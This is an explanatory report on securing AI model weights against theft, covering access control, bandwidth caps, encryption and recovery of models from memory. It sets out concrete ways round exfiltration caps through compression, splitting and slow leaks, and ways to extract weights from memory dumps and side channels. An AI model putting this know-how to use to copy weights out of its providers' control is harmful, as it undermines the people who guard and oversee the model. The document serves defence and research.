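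It is hard to place a company on this scale from outside, because each level is defined by the attacks it would stop, and the public mostly hears about attacks that succeed. The Fireworks breach does offer some evidence. Greig reports that Fireworks' investigators attributed the early October 2026 intrusion to a well-known criminal group seeking money. Level 3 should stop this kind of attacker, but the group reached model files, so the affected accounts were probably below level 3 at the time. However, RAND wrote its levels with the most advanced models in mind, and a company hosting customers' smaller models may never have aimed for level 3.

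The xAI and Mythos cases are weaker evidence about these levels, because the levels concern theft of weights and neither case is known to have involved it. A key that stayed valid for two months after an outside warning is a reason to doubt the rest of a company's security, but the company could still protect its weights well and only its query interface badly.

### Fewer readers, more approvals

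Of the controls that remain useful against a capable attacker, the simplest is to let fewer people and programs read the weights. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of losing a credential to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ people loses one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

For 200 people this comes to 87 per cent, and for ten people to just under 10 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and real thefts are not independent, because one breach can expose many passwords. But the number of readers matters a great deal under almost any assumption, and the main drawback of reducing it is inconvenience.

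Programs need the same treatment. After a leak in 2024, Hugging Face removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace who had done what, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. It also planned to replace its broad "read" and "write" tokens with ones that carry narrower permissions, and moved the affected secrets into a key-management service, which stores keys and controls their use. Fireworks also removed unnecessary privileges after its own breach, according to 林.

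Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying the weights alone. The storage system holds each request until a second authorised person approves it. A thief with one stolen credential gets nothing unless they can persuade that second person that the request is normal, which is easier if staff approve dozens of requests a day. The control works best when legitimate requests are rare enough for the approver to give each one some attention.

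Two-person approval works better for access by people than for access by machines. A large service starts new servers at all hours, and each needs the weights within minutes, which is too soon to wait for two engineers to approve the request. A provider can require two approvals to release a model and then let approved machines fetch it automatically. But an intruder who takes over one of those machines gets the weights without needing anyone's approval.

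A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it. If xAI's leaked key had expired after an hour, it would have been useless long before GitGuardian contacted the company's security team on 30 April. Expiry helps less against someone who has taken over the machine that receives each new credential, or who holds a signing key. An hour can also be enough to steal a model, since a thief with a fast connection could copy a terabyte of weights four times in that period.

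Logs don't stop a theft, but they help a company work out what happened. Fireworks took about a month after its first bulletin to discover that intruders had reached models. "No evidence of access" is meaningful when complete logs show no access, but means very little when the relevant records are missing or nobody has examined them yet. An intruder with administrator rights may also erase the logs on that machine, so the useful copy is one that the machine can add to but not change.

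### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Large models have one defensive advantage, which is that they take time to move. A file of $S$ bytes contains $8S$ bits. Over a connection that carries $r$ bits per second, the transfer takes at least

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table compares it with the 16-gigabyte file of a model with eight billion weights.

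| Outgoing speed | 1-terabyte model | 16-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 3.6 hours |

A provider can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which gives somebody time to notice a theft. According to 杨, Fireworks detected the October 24 intrusion on the day it happened, which is quick for the industry. A response within 24 hours would still be far too late to stop a thief with a 10-gigabit connection. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the thief would have moved at most 108 gigabytes by then, about a tenth of the terabyte model.

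A chat service can operate under a cap this low because it sends out little data. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, that is 200 bytes a second, so a 10-megabit connection could carry the bare text for 6,250 users at once. The real number would be much lower, because network software wraps each fragment of text in extra data. A service that returns images or video would need far more bandwidth. The provider also needs a fast route for sending weights to new serving machines, open only to approved destinations, and an intruder will look for that route.

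Compression is the most serious threat to a cap. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that an attacker could shrink a language model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, partly because a thief can accept decompression too slow for serving customers. At 10 megabits per second, the terabyte model would then take about 14 hours to send out with 16-fold compression and 2.2 hours with 100-fold. Compression would help less if the provider already stores its weights in compact form, and the thief also needs enough computing power inside the network to do it.

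A thief can instead split the file and send the parts from different machines. If the provider caps each machine separately, 100 machines each sending a hundredth of the file take 2.2 hours rather than 9.3 days. Sending small parts to different addresses may also avoid an alarm that looks for one large transfer. A cap on the total data leaving the cluster removes the time saving, because the parts add up to the same amount.

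A thief can also move the weights out slowly. At a tenth of a 10-megabit allowance, a terabyte takes 93 days to move, but the traffic may pass as ordinary use. Providers can respond by limiting the total amount sent over weeks as well as the speed at any moment, though a busy service will eventually send more than a terabyte legitimately. The provider then needs a way to tell answers from slices of weights, which an attacker can make difficult by encrypting the slices or disguising them as answers.

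Insiders can avoid the network entirely. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so someone with access to the machines can carry out a model that would take nine days to send. An administrator might also raise the cap for an afternoon and lower it again. Two-person approval should therefore cover changes to the cap and the use of removable drives, as well as the weights themselves. 杨 reports that after its breaches, Fireworks temporarily switched off customers' own uploads and downloads of datasets for some services. This inconvenienced customers, but it also stopped anyone with a stolen customer login from taking data out that way.

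## Encryption: why a model in use must be decrypted somewhere

Unlike access control, encryption still protects a model file after a thief has copied it, as long as the thief doesn't have the key. It fails against someone who controls the machine that runs the model, because that machine has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest sits in storage, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use sits in the memory of a machine that is computing with it.

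Disk encryption protects the data on a lost disk, but it may not protect a backup of that disk. The backup program receives decrypted files, so the backup will be plaintext unless the program encrypts it again. A provider can prevent this by encrypting the model file itself and storing the key separately. This also helps if someone steals a storage credential, because the credential then gives access only to ciphertext.

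An app package is data at rest too, and an encrypted model inside it stays unreadable until someone finds the key. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) searched 16,500 popular Android apps and found that developers had encrypted only 19.2 per cent of the models inside.

Encryption in transit protects against a tapped link, but not against an intruder on the machine at either end.

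Encryption in use means computing with the weights without ever decrypting them, which ordinary inference can't do. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, and good ciphertext looks like random numbers, so a network that used encrypted weights directly would produce nonsense.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that encryption cannot protect a running model has three premises.

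1. Ordinary inference computes on plaintext weights.
2. The running system must therefore be able to obtain those weights, either by getting the key or by having something else decrypt them for it.
3. An attacker who gains the system's privileges can obtain whatever the system can.

If all three hold, encryption cannot keep the weights from such an attacker. The weights' safety then depends on who can get the key and who can read the machine's memory while the model runs.

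The third premise covers an intruder who runs code as the serving program or has administrator rights. It does not cover every program on the machine, because an operating system normally stops one program from reading another's memory.

A cautious operator might keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt each layer just before using it, but this would slow the model down. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a file format for encrypted models, reports decrypting a table of weights of about 300 megabytes in 0.055 seconds. At that speed, decrypting a 16-gigabyte model takes about three seconds. An ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token, so each token would take about three seconds longer unless the operator spread the decryption over many processors. An attacker who stayed on the machine could still collect the layers as they were decrypted.

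Software therefore usually decrypts the weights once. CryptoTensors decrypts each table when the program first accesses it, then keeps the plaintext in memory. In one test, a model with eight billion weights took 24.4 seconds to load when encrypted and 10.5 seconds when unencrypted. Most of the extra time was spent copying data in memory rather than decrypting it.

### A server that asks for its key

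A well-run provider doesn't store the key next to the file. It keeps the key in a separate key-management service.

Usually, a data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The wrapped data key is useless without the master key, so it can be stored with the encrypted weights. Zhu and colleagues give each table of weights its own data key and store the wrapped keys at the start of the file. This adds less than 100 kilobytes to a model with eight billion weights.

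When a serving machine starts, it fetches the encrypted file and sends the wrapped data key and its own credential to the key-management service. The service checks the credential, uses the master key to unwrap the data key, and returns the unwrapped key. The machine then decrypts the weights and loads them.

An intruder who can run code on that machine as the serving program can send the same request with the same credential, and the service will return the data key because the request is valid. Against this intruder, encryption is only as strong as access control, and a longer key would not help.

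In the CryptoTensors design, a key broker (a service that releases keys after checking a policy) sends out the master key itself. An intruder who obtains it can decrypt every data key in the file and in any other file that uses the same master key. If the service instead keeps the master key and returns only data keys, an intruder who obtains one model's data keys can decrypt only that model.

Encrypting a stored model helps when different people or programs hold the permissions to read the file and to use the key. Staff who manage storage and backups can then do their jobs without being able to read the model, and a thief who steals their credentials gets only ciphertext. This advantage disappears if the same credential opens both the storage and the key service.

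A policy can narrow the conditions further, for instance by requiring a particular machine or an approved software version, but it matters who enforces it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) considers a model whose software checks for a valid permission before it answers. Someone with a clear-box copy can find the check and delete it. CryptoTensors files can carry a policy of this kind, enforced by the loading software, and a second policy enforced by the key broker. The broker's policy is stronger because the attacker cannot edit the broker's software. But the broker relies partly on what the machine reports about itself, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to falsify the report unless hardware signs it.

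Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the whole model file but no keys, and they leave the security of the key broker out of scope. Their format works as claimed under those assumptions, but a server breach can easily make those assumptions false.

### An app that decrypts its own model

An app developer has a harder problem, because the attacker may own the phone. The developer can put the decryption key in the app, have the app download it, or keep it in the phone's security hardware.

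Storing the decryption key in the app is the weakest choice. Verma (2021), in *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models*, notes that someone who takes the app apart can recover the key, even from the parts that are harder to read. Verma's Android design keeps the key on a server instead. The app requests the key over the internet, decrypts the model in its own memory and passes it to the software that runs the model. A 24-megabyte image model took 1.8 seconds to decrypt on an eight-core phone.

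This protects the model from someone who has only the app package. However, the phone's owner can run the genuine app and let it fetch the key. The server has no good way to tell this owner from an ordinary user, since both send the same request. Verma claims "maximum safety" for encryption compared with the alternatives. One alternative is to store a downloaded model in the app's private folder, which Verma criticises because an owner with full control of the phone can read the folder, but the same owner can also read the app's memory.

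Having the app download the key from a server gives the developer some control. The server can stop issuing keys for an old version of the app, or detect when one account requests a key a thousand times. However, the app then needs a connection whenever it loads the model, unless it saves the key on the phone, where the owner may find it.

Security hardware tests the second premise. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a component that can use a key for a program without revealing it. In *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, Bang and Lee gave each device its own TPM key and encrypted only the model's most important layers. Their prototype ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Encrypting two layers lengthened the first run from 100 to 127 milliseconds but did not slow later runs.

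A copy of the encrypted file is useless on any other device, because no other device has the key. But the TPM returns decrypted layers to the ordinary software, which needs them to run the model. Bang and Lee concede that an attacker with full control of the operating system can see these layers in memory. They call the exposure brief, which seems optimistic. Their software wipes its temporary decryption buffer, but later runs were as fast as those of an unprotected model, so it probably kept the decrypted layers in memory between runs. The attacker can combine them with the layers the developer never encrypted and run the model on any device.

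So the second premise still holds, because the system receives the decrypted weights even though it never receives the key, and an attacker who has those weights doesn't need the key.

A TPM can also refuse to decrypt unless the device started with approved software. This stops an attacker who boots the device from an altered system. This check is less useful against an attacker who lets the device start normally and then exploits a flaw to take it over.

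### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption challenges the first premise. It is a type of encryption that lets a computer do arithmetic on ciphertext and end up with an encrypted version of the right answer. Write $E(x)$ for the encrypted form of a number $x$. A machine without the key can compute

$$E(x) \oplus E(y) \to E(x+y), \qquad w \otimes E(x) \to E(wx)$$

where $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ are the cipher's own versions of addition and multiplication. A layer of a neural network consists mostly of sums and products, so a server can work through it without decrypting anything. Other steps, such as division, need approximations built from additions and multiplications. Each multiplication also uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further ones. When that runs out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, an expensive operation known as bootstrapping.

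The time needed to run a model on encrypted data has fallen quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, in 24.6 seconds on one data-centre GPU, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system, THOR. The same system processed a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, in 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100.

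Those times cover reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of just under 100 seconds per token for writing an answer with the same model. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours, compared with six seconds on a service that produces 50 tokens a second.

But these three systems encrypt the user's prompt, to hide it from the company that runs the server, and leave the weights in plaintext. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret only from the user, who never receives them. Someone who breaks into the server can therefore copy the model without breaking the encryption.

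The weights can in principle be encrypted instead. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypted weights and encrypted prompts as the two common choices, and notes that the choice affects speed. With encrypted weights, the result of the first layer is also encrypted, so from the second layer on the server has to multiply one ciphertext by another. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), this takes substantially more computation than the other operations. The times above are therefore probably too low for a system that hides the weights from its own server.

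The answers would also come out encrypted, so another machine would have to hold the key and decrypt them. If the same key decrypts the weights, an intruder who reaches both machines gets the model. Keeping the key off the serving machine would still make the weights safer, because the second machine could be small and closely guarded. It would only have to decrypt answers and could refuse to decrypt anything else, provided it could tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted slice of the weights.

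Some designs save time by sending intermediate results back to the user, who decrypts them, does the awkward steps and encrypts them again. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tested such a design on a model that processes DNA. One example took 1.86 hours on a single GPU, and the protection of the model was "operational rather than cryptographic". The user sees the inputs and outputs of each short stretch of the network and can work out its weights with ordinary regression, without breaking into the server.

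### Splitting the weights between machines

Multi-party computation also challenges the first premise. Several machines compute a result together, and none of them has all the data. In *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a version built for language models, the model's owner splits each weight into three random-looking pieces that add up to it on a scale that restarts like a clock. If the scale restarts at 100, a weight of 7 could become 45, 80 and 82, which add up to 207, equivalent to 7 on that scale. Each of three machines holds two of the pieces. The two pieces on any one machine reveal nothing about the weight, because the missing piece could be any number on the scale.

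To add two split numbers, the machines add the matching pieces. Multiplying them is harder. If the pieces of one number are $a_0, a_1, a_2$ and those of the other are $b_0, b_1, b_2$, the product has nine terms, one for each pairing of an $a$ with a $b$. Machine $i$ holds pieces $i$ and $i+1$ of both numbers (counting round from 2 back to 0), and adds up three of the terms:

$$a_i\,(b_i + b_{i+1}) + a_{i+1}\,b_i$$

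Together the three machines cover all nine. Each then disguises its share with random numbers and sends it to a neighbour, so every machine again holds two pieces of the result. A language model needs this kind of exchange throughout every layer, and steps other than simple sums and products need extra rounds. Dong and colleagues took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights.

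*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) still uses that figure as a benchmark, along with about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system running on ordinary processors. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, finds that most tests of encrypted inference stop at models the size of BERT. GPUs have since made encrypted inference faster. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) present a two-server GPU system that runs 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than its predecessor, but they treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise.

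The number of parties affects who can see the weights. In the usual arrangement, the two parties are the provider and the user, and the provider's machine still holds the whole model.

| System | Task measured | Hardware | Time | Weights on the provider's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | Plaintext |
| Fan and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds | Plaintext |
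| Yu and colleagues | Write one token | GPU | Under 100 seconds | Plaintext |
| BumbleBee | Write one token | Ordinary processors | About 8 minutes | Plaintext |
| Dong and colleagues | Write one token | Three computing parties | About 5 minutes | Split three ways |

Only the last of these would stop an intruder on one serving machine from copying the model. Even then, Dong and colleagues promise security only if the attacker controls no more than one of the three machines and follows the agreed procedure, and an intruder may not meet either condition. If one company runs all three machines and a single administrator's login gives access to them all, a thief with that login can collect every piece. The model's owner would need three operators who guard their machines separately and don't conspire, and would still have to protect the original, unsplit weights.

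Nearly every language model deployed today must be decrypted somewhere while in use, because the alternatives are thousands of times too slow for a chat service and most of them protect the user rather than the model's owner.

Isolation hardware decrypts the weights in memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which such hardware slowed computation by less than 7 per cent. A cheaper variant decrypts the model in a protected part of the processor and then lets only approved programs read it. Thistle, which sells such a system for small devices, warns that a privileged attacker can bypass it entirely unless the rest of the device is locked down.

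### What encryption still does

Most copies of a model sit unused in backups, in storage and on machines that are switched off, and a provider may lose track of some of them. Encryption protects all these copies as long as the key stays secret. It can also reveal tampering. The CryptoTensors format stores a short check value with each encrypted table, and decryption fails if anyone without the key has changed the table. An attacker who could write to a model store but had no key could damage the files, but could not replace a model with an altered one without detection.

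Encryption also lets a model's owner effectively delete copies without finding them. If every copy depends on the same master key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including an encrypted backup that a thief has already taken. This is especially useful on rented hardware, where the owner cannot check whether the cloud operator has wiped a disk.

A provider can do this without losing the model by wrapping the data keys under a new master key, updating the copies it wants to keep, and then destroying the old master key. For the eight-billion-weight model in CryptoTensors format, that means rewriting less than 100 kilobytes rather than 16 gigabytes. If the thief might already have the data keys, the provider has to re-encrypt its own copies with new data keys, and it can do nothing about the stolen copy.

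Destroying a model's encryption key deletes the model only if no copy of the key survives. But providers have good reason to back up their keys, because accidentally losing the only copy would also delete the model. Destroying the key doesn't remove plaintext from running servers, so the provider has to shut those down separately.

Finally, a key-management service can record each request for a key. These records can be easier to interpret than storage logs, because a server normally needs the key only when it loads the model. If a provider starts 20 servers in a day, it should see about 20 requests, and a request from a server that has been running for three weeks should be investigated. The records show that someone obtained the key, but not what they did with it. Neither they nor storage logs show an intruder copying the weights from a running server's memory.

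## Reading a model out of memory

To get a model out of a memory dump, an intruder has to find the decrypted weights in it and reassemble them. Weights are among the easier things to recover from memory, even though a dump is billions of bytes without labels.

### Why weights are easy to find

Model weights are harder to hide in memory than a decryption key. A key is a few dozen random-looking bytes, and a program can load it, use it once and overwrite it, so a memory dump taken afterwards may not contain it. A model with eight billion weights fills 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the program has to keep them all in memory because it needs them again for the next token. The weights are often the largest thing in memory, so a thief can start with the biggest blocks.

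Deployed weights also stay the same, so a thief can copy them in parts over several days. If a thief copied a model that slowly during training, the first layers in the copy would be older than the last ones, and they might not work together.

The memory layout also helps an attacker. The system can scatter a program's pages across the chip, but Jain and colleagues found little scattering under vLLM, a program for serving language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, 91 per cent of the address ranges sat on neighbouring physical pages, and with Qwen 3 14B, 96 per cent did.

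This matters because $n$ separate pieces can go in

$$n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$$

different orders. Eleven gigabytes of weights in 2-megabyte pages makes about 5,500 pieces, and no computer could try all their orders. If the pages lie side by side in long runs, the thief may have only ten pieces to arrange, which gives 3.6 million orders. Twenty pieces already give about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, so a thief would then need some other clue.

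Most developers build and run networks with one of a few software libraries, called frameworks, and the common ones store models in documented formats. A thief who knows a model's structure also knows how large each layer's tables should be, and can rule out most of the possible orders of the tables without trying them.

### What a dump contains and who can take it

The contents of a memory dump depend on where the attacker takes it. The table covers the five attacker positions, plus neighbours and operators on rented hardware.

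| What the attacker copies | What it contains | Who can usually copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of one process (a running program) | That program's data, including any weights in main memory | Code running as the serving program, or an administrator |
| Main memory of the whole host | Data of every program and of the operating system | An administrator, whoever controls the physical machine, or a person with physical access |
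| Accelerator memory | The weights in use, and intermediate results from users' requests | Code running as the serving program, or an administrator; in some research, a neighbour or a person with physical access |
| Traffic between processor and accelerator | Whatever crosses the link while the attacker is recording | A person with physical access |

A dump of the serving process, or even of the whole host, can miss the weights entirely. The program may release its copy of the weights in main memory after moving them to the GPU, and GPU memory has its own addresses that the main processor doesn't normally read. On phones and small boards with unified memory, a single dump can capture everything, as in the recovery of three networks from a Jetson board.

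The weights cross the link when the service starts, so an attacker who begins recording it a day later will mostly capture users' requests and the model's answers.

### Models taken from phones

The best-known study of models in memory dates from 2020, and its figures are now history. For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Zhichuang Sun and three colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that had models on the device. To tell which models were encrypted, they measured how random each file looked:

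$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value $i$. A file of pure noise scores 8, and good encryption looks like noise. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

By this test, 602 of the apps, or 41 per cent, left their models unprotected. On the largest Chinese store in the study, 66 per cent of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 26 per cent on Google Play.

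The researchers then chose 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models and ran each for about two hours on their own phones, with the access a phone's owner would have. Many were banking or loan apps that required a local bank account or phone number, so the researchers could get only 29 of the apps to use their models. They recovered decrypted models from 18 of those 29, which is 62 per cent, not the 66 per cent they report.

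That is also only 22 per cent of the 82 apps the researchers started with. Which figure is more useful depends on the attacker. A fraudster with a Chinese bank account would have got further into the loan apps than the four researchers in Boston did, so the lower figure probably understates the risk. The researchers also deliberately kept their tool simple to see what someone without much skill could do.

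Extra encryption didn't stop the researchers from taking decrypted models from the memory of two apps. One, a loan app, encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and then encrypted the archive. The other encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. Unusual file formats didn't help much either, because a decrypted model takes up about as much memory as its encrypted file, and that size can be used to locate it.

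Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried the same tool for *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, a survey of the gap between research and practice. They collected about 210,000 apps and found about 3,000 distinct models, of which only 27 were both encrypted and in a format the tool could read. They ran the tool on ten of the 27, chosen at random, and recovered no complete, useful model.

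Ruimin Sun worked on both the original study and the survey, so inexperience is not a good explanation for the retest's results. Some apps wouldn't run with the tool attached, and others asked for phone numbers or bank accounts that the researchers didn't have. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory, and Nayan and colleagues expect this to get worse as new frameworks appear. But the retest covered only ten models, and requiring a bank account does not really protect an app's model, so the retest is better evidence of how quickly an extraction tool becomes outdated than of how safe the models were.

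About a third of the distinct models in the same collection were unencrypted, so a thief would not have needed the tool to steal them. That share rose between 2020 and 2023. SafetyCore's model, which its attackers found unencrypted on the phone, is a later example.

The tool DeMistify could reuse models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83 per cent. According to Huang and colleagues, it analyses an app's code to find the parts that deal with the model, then monitors those parts as they run, so it can extract and reuse the model with much less manual work. Its success rate is not comparable with the 62 per cent in the 2020 study, which was for models that developers had apparently encrypted.

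More recently, Huang and colleagues (2026) called model stealing "far from trivial" because of custom encryption and frameworks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the papers on attacks, but half of those on defences, dealt with theft of models and similar property.

### What Hermes and TunnelS read from servers

Research on servers has concentrated on attackers who cannot run code as the serving program and have to read the hardware from outside.

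The main example of an attack on the link between processor and GPU is Hermes, which records the traffic between them. According to Nayan and colleagues, it produces a copy of the whole model, with the same weights and an equivalent structure, although the size of the recording device's buffer limits what it can capture. Jain and colleagues add that the traffic includes the data's destination addresses in memory, which help the attacker work out where each layer starts and how big it is.

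Jain and colleagues logged the transfers in software and generated the traffic that a device would have recorded, rather than building the device. They recovered an exact copy of a two-class classifier, which is far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. The same method should in principle work on larger models, because their weights cross the same link, but the attacker would have to record many gigabytes without losing much of the data. The attacker would also have to install the device before the service started, or wait for a restart.

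TunnelS, an attack described by Jain and colleagues, reads a GPU's memory using spare capacity on its link while the model continues to answer users. Most of the link's capacity was unused in their tests. Traffic peaked at 6 gigabytes a second while the weights were loading, on a link that can carry 32, and was lower afterward.

It is less clear who could do this, because Jain and colleagues describe the attacker in two ways. In one passage, the attacker uses a machine that takes no part in serving the model, with a modified graphics driver, and runs nothing on the victim's machine. In another, the attacker has physical access to the accelerator. The first attacker might be another customer of the same cloud company, while the second has to get into the building. Until it is clear which kind of access the attack requires, the work is better evidence of what a dump of accelerator memory reveals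 than of how easily an outsider could take one.

Jain and colleagues rebuilt models from a memory dump, assuming that the attacker knew the model's structure and had one input with its correct output. They joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the rebuilt model gave the correct output. In about eight hours they could rebuild models of up to 11 gigabytes, which is the size of 16 of Llama's layers but smaller than the full eight-billion-weight version.

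Copying the memory is much faster than rebuilding the model from it. At the measured speed, an attacker could copy 48 gigabytes over the link in about 45 seconds, then rebuild the model elsewhere. A provider who noticed the attack within a minute would probably be too late to stop the copying.

Memory may also hold data after a program has finished with it. If a GPU doesn't clear its memory between customers, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left. Jain and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, an attack of this kind that read language models' responses. Ordinary memory chips also keep their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer when cold, so someone with physical access may have time to read them on another machine. This is harder with the memory of a data-centre GPU, which manufacturers build into the same package as the processor.

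### Memory forensics

Investigators can have legitimate reasons to recover a model from memory. After a self-driving car crashes, for example, they may need the exact model that was running in it. The manufacturer's stored copy won't match if the car's model has kept learning since the car left the factory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called AiP that rebuilds such a model from one dump of main memory and one of GPU memory. In tests on 30 models with up to 94 million weights, AiP recovered every model exactly.

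AiP needs dumps of both GPU memory and main memory because a GPU stores weights end to end, with nothing to mark where one layer's table stops and the next begins. The program's records in main memory give those locations. Jain and colleagues could rebuild models from GPU memory alone because their attacker already knew the structure and could check each guess against a correct answer. AiP works without prior knowledge of the particular model.

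Recovering a model's weights from memory can make a backdoor much easier to find. Oygenblik and colleagues simulated a car whose model someone had slowly poisoned with a backdoor, and compared two ways of looking for it. A test that used the recovered weights found the backdoor in every poisoned model in about an hour and a half, plus up to six hours to recover the model first. The other test, which could only query the model, took between 41 and 58 hours and found no backdoors.

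A recovered model may still not run if its developers wrote some of its layers themselves, because the weights don't include the code for those layers. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, ZEN, that recovers this code from memory too. ZEN finds the closest match to the unknown model in a library of public ones and works out what the developers changed. It matched all 21 test models, including Llama 3, to the right public model, even when up to 83 per cent of a model was customised. In one example, it picked out the 342 functions that belonged to the model from the 59,054 in a drone's memory.

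ZEN works from a memory dump of the whole host, so encrypting the stored files doesn't affect it. It assumes that the developers used Python and common frameworks and that the hardware doesn't encrypt the memory.

A thief could use the same methods to get both the weights and the software needed to run them from one machine.

### Side channels

A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as how long it takes, how much power it draws, or how it uses a cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor may share. Someone who measures these traces has to infer the model from them instead of reading the weights from memory.

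Attackers usually learn the model's structure first, because a larger layer takes longer to compute and moves more data, which is fairly easy to see from outside. The values of individual weights have much less effect on what an outsider can measure, because multiplying by a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes practically the same time whatever the numbers are.

Published attacks fit this pattern fairly well. Nayan and colleagues list 14 that work from side channels or from traffic inside the device. Eleven recover a model's structure, and six of those also recover weights. Hermes is the only one they list as recovering the whole model, and it isn't really a side-channel attack, since the weights themselves pass through the recording device. Some of the recovered weights are estimates. DeepEM, for example, finds the structure from electromagnetic signals, then approximates the weights using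 a form of machine learning.

Two attacks on phones infer a model's structure by observing the phone's hardware as the model runs. In the attack Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker records a phone's power use while it runs public models, trains a predictor on the recordings, and uses the predictor to infer the structure of a private model. This attack doesn't require malicious code on the phone. DeepCache identifies the types and settings of a compiled model's layers by monitoring the cache.

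These attacks are hard to use outside a laboratory. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of one attack, DeepSniffer, but it failed on models from real apps because it couldn't work with their logs. They also note that the attacker often has to share hardware with the victim and collect many measurements without anyone noticing.

Knowing a model's structure is of little use on its own if the developer has already published it. If the design is secret, the structure could be valuable, because the attacker needed it to rebuild Llama's layers from GPU memory. A thief might get further with both a side channel and a memory dump than with either alone.

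### Shortening the exposure

The simplest counter-measure is to overwrite decrypted weights as soon as the program has finished with them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* describes 15 recovered models, 12 of which were still intact in memory that the app was about to release. Clearing that memory earlier would have taken almost no work and defeated the researchers' easiest method. But they recovered the other three models by different methods, including from an app that was still using its model, and a patient attacker could have tried those methods on the other 12.

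Clearing also protects only the copy that the program clears, and software often keeps others in memory, as Bang and Lee's prototype probably did. On a server with separate GPU memory, it makes sense to wipe the copy in main memory once the weights have reached the GPU. A later dump of the serving process's main memory would then contain no weights, although the GPU would still hold them.

Decrypting one layer at a time, though slow, would limit what a single dump contains. If the program erased each of $L$ equal layers before decrypting the next, the dump would capture only $1/L$ of the model, about 3 per cent with 32 layers.

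Someone who can watch the memory continuously will still have the whole model by the end of the first token. Because every token needs every layer again, even someone who can look only at random moments will collect them all eventually. If each layer is exposed for the same length of time, the average number of looks they need is

$$L\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

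Capturing all 32 layers takes about 130 looks at memory, or a little over two minutes at one look a second. The attacker can combine the pieces because the weights are the same each time. Shortening each exposure doesn't help if the attacker can keep coming back.

Decrypting layer by layer is more useful against someone who sees memory at only one moment, such as a thief who finds a crash dump (a copy of memory that a system saves automatically when a program fails) or steals a saved snapshot of a virtual machine. The thief would get one layer in plaintext and the others encrypted. But if the decryption key was also in memory, the thief could decrypt the rest, so the protection depends on keeping the key somewhere the dump doesn't reach, such as a TPM. A provider can also stop its serving machines from saving crash dumps that include the weights, which is easier and doesn't slow the model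 down.

Some programs try to detect debuggers, the tools that developers use to pause a program and inspect its memory. An app that finds one attached can refuse to decrypt its model. It is unclear how many apps do this. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and his colleagues blamed the limits of their own tool when they failed to extract models from apps that did run them. Oygenblik and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper as evidence that techniques of this kind protected about 33 per cent of the models it analysed.

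An attacker who owns the phone can edit the app to remove its check for attached debugging tools. They can also copy the phone's entire memory from outside the app, which the check doesn't detect. On a provider's own servers, the check is more useful as an alarm, because there is rarely a good reason to attach a debugger to a program that is serving customers. If the server immediately reports the attempt to another machine, the administrator who made it will find it hard to erase the record.

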